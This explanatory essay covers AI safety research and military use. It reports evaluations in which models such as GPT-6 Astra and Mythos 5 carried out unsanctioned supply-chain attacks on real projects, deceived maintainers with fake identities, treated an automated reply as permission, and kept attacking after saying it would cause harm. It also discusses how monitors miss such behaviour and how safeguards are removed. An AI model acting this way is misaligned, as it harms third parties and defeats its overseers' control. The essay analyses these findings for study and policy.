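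If total civilian deaths fell while the units pursued similar aims, that would support the White House's position. If officers approved many more strikes near civilians and total deaths rose, the critics would have the better case. Even this study could not show whether leaders start more wars, because wars are rare and have many causes. Armies also keep most of these records secret. Neither side yet has the evidence to say whether better reliability would raise or lower total civilian deaths.

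### Measuring dangerous skills

An attacker can learn from an evaluation which model to use and what an attack might cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an example from December 2026. With help from the security company SpecterOps, UK AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. Models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

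GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A hostile agency that reads these results can skip its own trials of GPT-5.6 Sol and plan a budget.

An attacker should not expect the same results against a real company, because UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more access than the testers had intended. UK AISI acknowledges in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its security team. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that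 GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved one at the top level. Knowing these limits also helps an attacker see which targets are not yet worth the effort.

The test itself may be more useful than the scores. Someone with a copy of Zero Energy can use it to train a model by repeatedly running the model on it and rewarding the runs that get furthest, which is a common way to train AI agents. A rich state could build its own practice network, so a copy would mainly save it time and design work. This danger is inferred from how training works, and there is no documented case of it.

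Defenders also learned from the result, mostly how urgently they need to act. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if nobody can properly monitor them. He admitted that none of this advice was new.

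### What attackers and defenders learn from one finding

UK AISI published another finding in September 2026 that both attackers and defenders can use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model before its release. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the target depends on instead of breaking into the target directly. Other models had recently tried this on real projects during tests, without being asked.

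The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. GPT-6 Astra had to solve a hacking challenge on a small network. It usually began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated everything outside, so no real computer was at risk. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block hacking.

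According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never carried out a supply-chain attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside the test and sometimes invented identities to deceive their maintainers. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behavior, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation and sometimes gave that as its excuse, but some of its evidence was wrong. In one run, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake.

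A defender can use several details immediately. In the ten scenarios that produced the most attacks in early testing, the researchers added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It received only an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval. Anyone who runs such an agent should make it stop when no human answers.

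Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch figures showed GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A buyer who had seen only those figures would have expected the newer model to behave better, but it behaved worse in UK AISI's scenarios.

A follow-up study gives defenders reason not to rely on what a model says about its own conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an attack that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted on a real software project. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm. But when left to continue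 its task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. Defenders therefore need barriers outside the model, such as a test network with no internet connection.

An attacker learns less from the September report. Souly and colleagues measured how often a model attacks without being asked, whereas a real attacker would ask it to. The 29.2% is therefore not a measure of how often an attack would succeed on request, and simulated maintainers are poor evidence of how real ones would react. The attacker does learn that GPT-6 Astra can plan and carry out the whole sequence, and at which stages it tends to get stuck. To use that knowledge, he would probably need a version without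 OpenAI's filters, which an intelligence agency is more likely to get than a criminal is.

A military cyber command could benefit from the defender's lesson. If it wants an AI agent to attack one enemy network, it has to trust the agent not to corrupt software that hospitals in neutral countries also use. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut such behaviour from 52% of runs to 8%. Those hospitals would be safer, and the command would be closer to a usable autonomous weapon. A less scrupulous agency might instead leave its instructions vague and blame the model for whatever it attacks.

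### Building models without safeguards

Someone who knows how a developer restrains its model also knows which restraints to leave out when building another. OpenAI describes several layers of protection against hacking: the model's trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside it, and later checks for misuse. A developer can switch off a classifier for a chosen customer without changing the model, as OpenAI's arrangements with UK AISI show. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are harder to remove, but an agency that learned the training methods behind them could build a model without them that helped with any target its officers named.

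Capable states probably gain little from being told how safeguards work. Much of the research is public, and safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove than those on closed models. A state that trains its own model can leave them out. With a closed model, the developer's cooperation matters more than knowledge of the safeguards, because only the developer can provide a version without them. UK AISI's tests show what models may do with their classifiers off, but they are not evidence that anyone has built an unrestrained model by studying safety research.

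Knowledge of how developers detect misuse may be more valuable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A defender can respond by checking a model's actions as well as its explanations. Someone who wants to avoid detection can use the same finding until the developer fixes the weakness.

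### Passing it on

Every organisation that receives safety knowledge can lose control of it. The White House memorandum orders agencies to set up shared exchanges for data and models, encourages joint red-team exercises with companies, and asks for a strategy to share findings about foreign AI with allies. Each arrangement increases the number of people and computers that hold the material. A leak may also do more harm than the original sharing did, because it may pass the material to a less skilled recipient, such as an armed group, that could not have worked out what a major intelligence agency could largely have worked out itself.

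The harm a leak does depends on what leaks. Righetti and Boulanin point out that a finished software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, and that even experts struggle to reuse code that hasn't been properly tested and documented. A slide about brittleness would therefore do little damage, but a working attack tool could do a lot. They also give examples of civilian technology reaching military users and armed groups. ROS, an open robotics system, now has a military version, and the Islamic State has used open-source software to fly drones. This software was already public, so the examples show that useful tools spread, but not that confidential briefings do.

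Tests that went wrong in 2026 provide better evidence about trusted partners. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the testers allowed live internet access so that the models could download tools, and they switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model. Several models then acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment. These cases show that even competent partners can lose control of a model with reduced safeguards, although no secret knowledge leaked.

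Partners can limit what each person sees. When UK AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's attack, they let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions with the sensitive details removed. This protects the documents, but the researchers who read the full transcripts may still remember those details.

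## Why do some researchers refuse to teach defence audiences, and are their reasons good?

Some researchers avoid these risks by refusing to share their work with armed forces. An engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the US government during the war. The engineer worked for Boeing, according to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

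Strand explains in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener did the wartime research because he thought he should help the war effort. Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced him that giving out scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that anyone who spread information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He also predicted that guided missiles would only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He was wrong about that, since air-defence missiles such as the Patriot now protect cities. The strength of a refusal based on how people will use a technology depends on how accurate that prediction is.

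Wiener knew he could not stop the engineer from getting the paper. It belonged to a government body, and he admitted that anyone who tried hard enough could get it. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article in a socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener mainly wanted other scientists to think about how they would respond to such a request.

Wiener later accepted part of his critics' case and gave up secrecy, but he still declined to work for the military. According to Triclot, he came to expect that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences, and decided it was better to publicise the computer than to keep quiet. To avoid military money, he left computer research, which depended mostly on military funders, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

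### What AI researchers say

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked American AI professionals how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded projects. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 responses (4%). Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

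When respondents gave reasons in their own words, 65% named doing good as a convincing reason to take such work, and 59% named doing harm as a convincing reason not to. From a list of drawbacks, they most often chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. The Pentagon had just adopted its ethical principles for AI, but two-thirds of those asked knew nothing about them, and over half said the principles did not change their willingness to take such work.

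The answers depended heavily on the project. Each person read about one of five imaginary contracts and said whether they would work on it. The share willing was 86% for a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief and 42% (8 of 19 people) for one to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets. The groups were small, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. Respondents were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's office software than on disaster relief. Perhaps some objected to the customer as well as to weapons, or perhaps office software interested them less.

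CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a second survey and reports that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on defence projects. Aiken and colleagues still call their own findings preliminary. Respondents resembled the wider group in their jobs, cities and employers, but may have held different opinions about the military. The survey also predates ChatGPT and did not single out safety researchers. It had no question about teaching officers how AI fails, and someone who would refuse to build a headset for soldiers might still be willing to do that.

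In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a public letter urging their own leaders to refuse too. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

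In an April letter, over 600 Google employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. About two-fifths of the signatories came from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

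A few people resigned, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and left in March, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who left in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori resigned over the company's current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

These letters cannot show how common such objections are, because only people who agree with a letter sign it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes a DeepMind researcher who said the April letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. That is less than 1% of the staff of Google's parent company, which employs well over 100,000 people. But the same researcher said many staff did not know about the deal and some had not heard of the letter,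 and others may have feared for their jobs. The letters are better evidence of what the objectors dislike, which is mostly supplying models for uses they cannot see. Supplying a model gives an army far more than a lecture on how it fails.

### Complicity and loss of control

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits with your help. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) make a very broad case that AI researchers share responsibility for AI weapons. They borrow Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", a person who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because military money has shaped their field since the 1960s, technology companies pass their work on to armies, and the researchers gain grants, salaries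 and status. They advise colleagues to refuse military money and collaboration where possible.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say they do not mean to assign blame, and their idea of complicity is too broad to settle whether someone should give a particular lecture. It covers a researcher who briefs an air force, one who only publishes papers, and one who refuses all contact with soldiers but draws a salary from the same industry. In the stricter sense, a researcher is complicit only if the customer commits a wrong, the researcher's help contributed to it, and the researcher had some reason to expect it.

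Suppose a researcher tells a room of officers that language models often contradict themselves, and one of the officers later orders an unlawful strike. She has not contributed to the strike, but she would have if she had taught his staff how to stop a model from refusing to choose targets, and she could have foreseen that result.

Those who refuse could answer that a researcher often can't tell in advance how an army will use her help. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that the Google employees wrote that classified uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Secrecy makes this worse by removing the usual ways to learn how the work was used, such as published papers,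 press reports and complaints from users.

This is a good reason to be careful with models and unpublished methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold warnings, since people are more likely to ignore a warning than to exploit it. It is also not a reason to avoid repeating published work, because an author has no control over a paper's readers either. The questions after a talk may be riskier than the slides, because an officer can ask how a finding applies to the system his unit is building, and the lecturer may give him a useful answer before considering whether she should.

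### Legitimacy, money and the trust of colleagues

A respected safety researcher can make a military programme look safer than it is, whatever she teaches. An army could put her name in a presentation to politicians and ignore what she taught. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that even basic research for the military makes the relationship seem normal. The DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that once companies get used to handing over general-purpose AI with few constraints, the contract terms become hard to tighten.

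This matters less if the researcher can speak publicly. A researcher who publishes her slides and says who paid her can contradict an army that misrepresents her, but an adviser who has signed a secrecy agreement cannot. Joining an ethics panel is also riskier in this respect than giving a lecture, because a ministry can cite the panel even if it ignores the panel's advice.

Some researchers object to defence money because it can change which questions researchers ask. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, report that Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for computer science, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion, or 95% of the federal total, in 2023. Potential value overstates the growth,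 since defence spending on AI nearly tripled over the same period according to a source that Widder and colleagues cite. Even so, a department that depends on one funder may drop the questions that funder dislikes without being told to.

There is some civilian money for alignment, but not enough for everyone who wants it. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI runs with companies, charities and other governments, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications in its first round and made 60 grants. Some of the researchers it turned down may look to defence agencies instead. The risk of becoming dependent on those agencies is a reason not to live on defence grants, but a university lecturer with a secure salary can talk to a staff college for an afternoon without depending on it for anything.

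Researchers who have contact with the military can also lose the trust of colleagues, especially abroad. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted in their 2024 paper that military interest in AI would lead to censorship of civilian research, monitoring of researchers and less international collaboration. They want universities and companies to declare publicly how much military work they accept. Their prediction is plausible, though they did not measure these effects. A Chinese scientist might well stop sending drafts to an American who briefs US Cyber Command. Losing that trust would hurt safety work in particular, because rival states are unlikely to agree on limits for AI unless scientists on both sides believe each other.

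Being open about the audience, the material and the payment would reduce this loss but not remove it. Some of the anger at Google was about secrecy. The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company had never clearly told its staff it was negotiating. Wiener also attacked military secrecy in the letter announcing his refusal. He thought that keeping scientists apart would make them irresponsible and eventually kill science.

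### Would someone else do it?

People who work with armed forces often say that the work will go ahead without them, and with less care. There is some good evidence that it will go ahead. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, through which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and US Central Command reportedly relied on the resulting system in the 2026 war against Iran. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI signed a deal for classified work soon afterwards.

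Neither case shows that the replacements took less care, because outsiders can't compare what the Pentagon got with what it would have got otherwise. Besides changing the supplier, the 2018 protest led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons, and that promise stayed on its website until February 2025.

People are responsible for the work they do, even if someone else would have done it. Suppose a burglar needs a driver and three people are willing. The one who drives is an accomplice, even though his choice made less difference because one of the others would have replaced him.

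Researchers also have no reason to accept just because someone equally good would otherwise do the work. If the help is harmful and there is a 90% chance that someone else would provide it, refusing still prevents a tenth of the harm on average. The prospect of being replaced is a reason to accept only if the replacement would do the job worse, for example by skipping a test that would show that a model fails in its users' language.

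A small change in the odds of being replaced can reverse this calculation. Suppose a researcher thinks her work on a targeting program would contribute to ten wrongful deaths, and a careless replacement's would contribute to twelve. If the army has a 90% chance of finding that replacement, her refusal leads to 10.8 deaths on average, so accepting looks slightly better. If the chance is 80%, her refusal leads to 9.6, so refusing looks better. Nobody deciding whether to advise an army knows the odds that precisely, and people who want the job will tend to overestimate them.

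Refusing also has more effect when people do it together. Each of a hundred specialists can truthfully say that ninety-nine others could take the job, but if all hundred refuse, the army has nobody. This matters most for scarce skills, such as training a frontier model to follow orders. Thousands of people could explain automation bias to a class of officers, so a boycott of that teaching would achieve nothing.

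Their bargaining power seems to be shrinking, though. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they organised. She also said that companies now hope AI will replace engineers.

### Just wars and influence from the inside

A country may need to defend itself, and AI that works properly could help it do so. This argument will not persuade a pacifist. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia write that killing a person is always a profound and unrepairable harm, and someone who concludes from this that all war is wrong has a consistent reason to refuse to teach any army. Most people accept some wars, as did Wiener, who helped fight one, so they have to ask what a particular armed force is likely to do.

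A military's aims can change during a single research project. In April 2026, President Trump threatened to bomb "every" bridge and power plant in Iran. Experts told The Washington Post that such strikes would violate international law. An American researcher might gladly help the same armed forces shoot down missiles aimed at a city but refuse to help them plan those strikes. She cannot take back what she has taught when the orders change, so it makes sense to prefer subjects that are useful mainly for protection. Appeals to national defence seem to work best on people who already favour military work. In the CSET survey, 40% of those who felt positive about Pentagon work said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

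Researchers who refuse may also lose the chance to influence what armies do. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor who sits on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, makes this case in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*. She thinks armed forces are still early enough in adopting AI for outsiders to steer them. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired general who now advises defence start-ups, adds that people discuss the risks of acting much more than the risks of inaction. But Taddeo also notes that debate on autonomous weapons began in 2012, and by 2021 the weapons were in use with no new regulation. She blames polarised debate, but the delay also shows that years of expert discussion can change very little.

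Nuclear arms control is a better example of how experts can help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors could check that the Soviet Union was complying. Two researchers at a US government laboratory wrote the paper, and they have a professional interest in such cooperation, but the example is a good one. There is not yet a comparable way to inspect an AI model and prove what it will do. Researchers who refuse to improve weapons can still help to develop one, but probably not if they also refuse all contact with defence officials.

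Staying inside an organisation does not guarantee influence either. One DeepMind scientist wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, and Google signed it anyway. Outside pressure sometimes works. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a workers' campaign with helping to force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. Whether someone is inside or outside, their influence probably depends on whether the organisation needs something they can withhold, so an army has little reason to listen to an adviser who would never resign.

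### The AICRAFT dispute

These arguments came up in early 2026, when AE Studio, an American company that does alignment research, invited applications to a programme called AICRAFT. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded the programme. AE Studio planned to choose six alignment researchers and lend each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about four hours explaining an idea and receive $1,000 and at least 60 hours of the engineers' work. The most promising projects might continue for three months. AE Studio wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested, and hoped that good results would persuade the government to fund alignment on a much larger scale.

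One strongly anti-war critic objected that the AI safety community should not welcome such an invitation, because armies want alignment so that they can build the most dangerous AI they can still control. The critic compared this to an oil company coming to an environmental conference to recruit experts in cleaner drilling. The critic also argued that obeying an army does not make a model safe enough, and that AI needs firm moral principles such as peace and respect for the law.

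Defenders of the programme replied that the money came from the Pentagon's basic research budget, and compared it to grants from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American science. They also said that the Pentagon would build AI regardless, and that its systems would be less well aligned if alignment researchers stayed away.

The reply that the work is only "basic research" is weak. Widder and colleagues searched 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read some of them closely. One call, for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, defined basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but required the work to be "related to long-term national security needs" and listed training students for the defence workforce among its aims. Another basic-research call suggested that laser sensing could support artillery targeting.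 Widder and colleagues conclude that the label shields researchers from moral questions about their work. They chose the examples by judgement, so they cannot say how common such wording is, and calls for proposals show what funders hope for, which may differ from what an army later uses. Still, the examples show that "basic" describes how far research is from a product and gives little indication of why the funder wants it.

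AICRAFT's own publicity supports this reading. AICRAFT told applicants that DARPA wanted military-grade AI and that armed forces could not field systems with hidden objectives. Vaiana of AE Studio later promoted another DARPA programme in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, calling it a crucial step towards getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". In another notice, he describes a government-funded programme with the same two-week format, in which each proposal must address one of six questions chosen by the organisers. The questions may be good, but requirements like this lead researchers to adopt a funder's priorities.

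The critic's argument has gaps too. The funder's motive does not determine who benefits from the result. A method for detecting hidden objectives in a model would help a hospital as much as an army, provided the researcher could publish it. One prospective applicant asked who would own the results and what obstacles there would be to publishing them. The answers matter more than which budget category the money comes from, because the army gets no private advantage from results that everyone can read, whereas a researcher whose results only DARPA can read is in effect a military consultant.

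The critic's alternative, giving models firm principles, also needs alignment research, because nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Refusing DARPA's money would not keep the results from armies, which could also use techniques developed with civilian funding.

The defenders' claim that military AI will go ahead anyway applies only partly to AICRAFT. The programme asked for ideas that would otherwise go untested, so even if the Pentagon builds AI regardless, it might not get a particular improvement without the researcher who proposed it. A researcher whose idea worked would deserve some credit for the accidents it prevented, but would also share responsibility for any weapon that the army could use only because the idea had made it reliable enough.

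Researchers therefore had good reason to apply if they had a publishable idea for detecting deception, and good reason to stay away if their idea was to make models follow orders more dependably and they had no right to publish the results.

### From teaching to building

Teaching is different from building a weapon, but there are several steps in between. Consider a program that labels vehicles in drone footage:

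| What the researcher does | Example | What the army gains |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches about risks | Explains that such programs often fail in unfamiliar terrain | Reasons to test the program, delay it or forbid some uses |
| Teaches methods | Shows staff how to find the conditions in which a program fails | A skill it can apply to its own systems and an enemy's |
| Advises on a system | Tests the army's program and recommends changes | A better version of that program |
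| Builds the system | Trains the program | A capability it may not have had |

A researcher generally contributes more to any particular strike further down the table, but she does not necessarily have less control. Someone who advises on one program knows its purpose, can watch it develop and can leave if that purpose changes, whereas someone who teaches a method may never learn where her students applied it. Advising can therefore be easier to defend than teaching, if the researcher approves of the system.

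The system's purpose matters as much as how closely a researcher works on it. In her book on the ethics of AI in defence, Taddeo distinguishes between support work, hostile acts without physical force, such as cyberattacks, and physical attacks. The harm from a mistake generally increases in that order. Deverell sees little sense in stopping an army from using AI for logistics when civilian companies are allowed to use it for the same thing. Someone who builds software to schedule truck repairs probably has less to justify than someone who only advises on which houses to bomb. The comparison is imperfect because repaired trucks also carry ammunition.

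A public lecture on automation bias for the officials who buy an army's software is about the easiest kind of teaching to defend. The material is already public, the officials can delay or cancel a purchase, and the lecture will probably lead to more testing. Nobody has to accept every invitation, but few people other than pacifists have a good reason to refuse to give such a lecture. Researchers who distrust an army can justify refusing to build or improve its weapons much more easily than refusing to explain to it what can go wrong.

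Whether a lecture should be given can depend on who is listening, even if the slides stay the same. If the listeners belong to a unit that investigators have linked to unlawful strikes, the lecture still teaches them little that is dangerous, but it lends them respectability, and they may not intend to act on its warning. It might be better to address the military lawyers who can stop the unit, or the politicians who oversee it. Triclot describes how Wiener, worried about automation, looked for a different audience: he met trade union leaders and corresponded for years with Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, whose members stood to lose their jobs.

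Changing what is taught matters more when the material is unpublished or concerns a specific system. A researcher who has found an unfixed flaw in a widely used model could tell the developer first, and wait until the flaw is fixed before briefing any army, even a friendly one.

The audience's purpose is the hardest fact to check, because the host may not know what colleagues will do with the material. A researcher can at least ask which system the audience works on, who else will receive the slides, whether she may publish them and what decision the briefing is meant to inform. If the host will not answer, the researcher would be unable to follow what happens to her work, which is a good reason to offer only what is already public.

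## What do security agencies already receive from AI developers and researchers?

AI companies already give security agencies far more than a researcher withholds by declining an invitation to brief an armed force. Developers give government testers whole models before public release, often with some safeguards turned off. Since June 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, has also had a formal role in deciding which models need special review. In return, the companies receive findings about their own products and occasionally knowledge that only a government has.

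### Testing at CAISI

In the United States, the main channel is CAISI, a civilian body. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as building on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give the government access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

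Developers give CAISI models to evaluate, usually before release. They frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards so that refusals don't keep testers from finding out, for example, how much information the model can give about nerve agents. CAISI's staff test the model, sometimes with evaluators from elsewhere in government. These evaluators also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts convened by CAISI. When the Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Pentagon, the NSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories. Military and intelligence specialists can therefore take part in the tests, even though developers deal with a civilian body.

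The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some test questions are themselves secret. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can correct a mistake in a warhead design has to know the right answer, and cannot type secret design details into a company's ordinary website.

Developers get the results and decide what to do about them, since NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. OpenAI, for instance, had an interest in fixing the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent. The government learns what the newest models can do and how American AI compares with foreign AI.

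By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. This shows that the channel is in regular use, but the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or how often developers changed a product because of them. An agency that sends an evaluator to a test does not thereby get a model to use in operations. But NIST does not explain how evaluators may later use what they learned, even if their normal job is to break into foreign networks.

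### The British arrangement

UK AISI does much the same work, and developers take part voluntarily there too. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is separate from the Ministry of Defence. In the best-documented case, from 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes and unguarded models. In return, the institute's testers showed OpenAI where the biological safeguards failed.

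The institute has been close to the security services from the start. The director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, joined the advisory board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the risks of advanced models. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

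GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre helped design the Zero Energy tests. UK AISI published the results, and the centre then helped spread a warning that anyone could use.

GCHQ also takes part in offensive cyber operations, and its offensive staff could read the same published results. This gave them no private advantage, because everyone else could read the results too. They would gain more from the full transcripts of the attacks or from an afternoon talking with the people who ran the tests.

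### The NSA's part in testing new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which ordered the creation of another channel. It covers only one danger, the ability of AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computers. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set the channel up. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They only consult Commerce, the parent department of CAISI.

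The process has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would cross that threshold.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
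4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure their own systems.

The 30 days in the order come before a developer releases a model to trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes them as days before the model's release. Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before ordinary customers. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the order.

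The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Depending on how strict it is, the condition on "use" might stop the NSA from using a model against a foreign network during the 30 days. The order leaves the details to a framework that officials were to design with the developers. In return, the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to share.

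Developers may end up giving agencies information about a model as well as the model itself. The Congressional Research Service expects that as developers cooperate more closely with defence and civilian agencies, the agencies will ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also points out that having so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract attackers.

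Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model, so a company can decline to take part in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the scheme's possible gaps, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the dangers.

But this clause only limits what officials can do under section 3, and they have other powers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how reviews worked informally while officials were still writing the framework. During that time, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider launch. De Mooy suspects that the companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.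 If she is right, the scheme is less voluntary than its written terms suggest, although the companies also had their own reasons to want a dangerous model tested.

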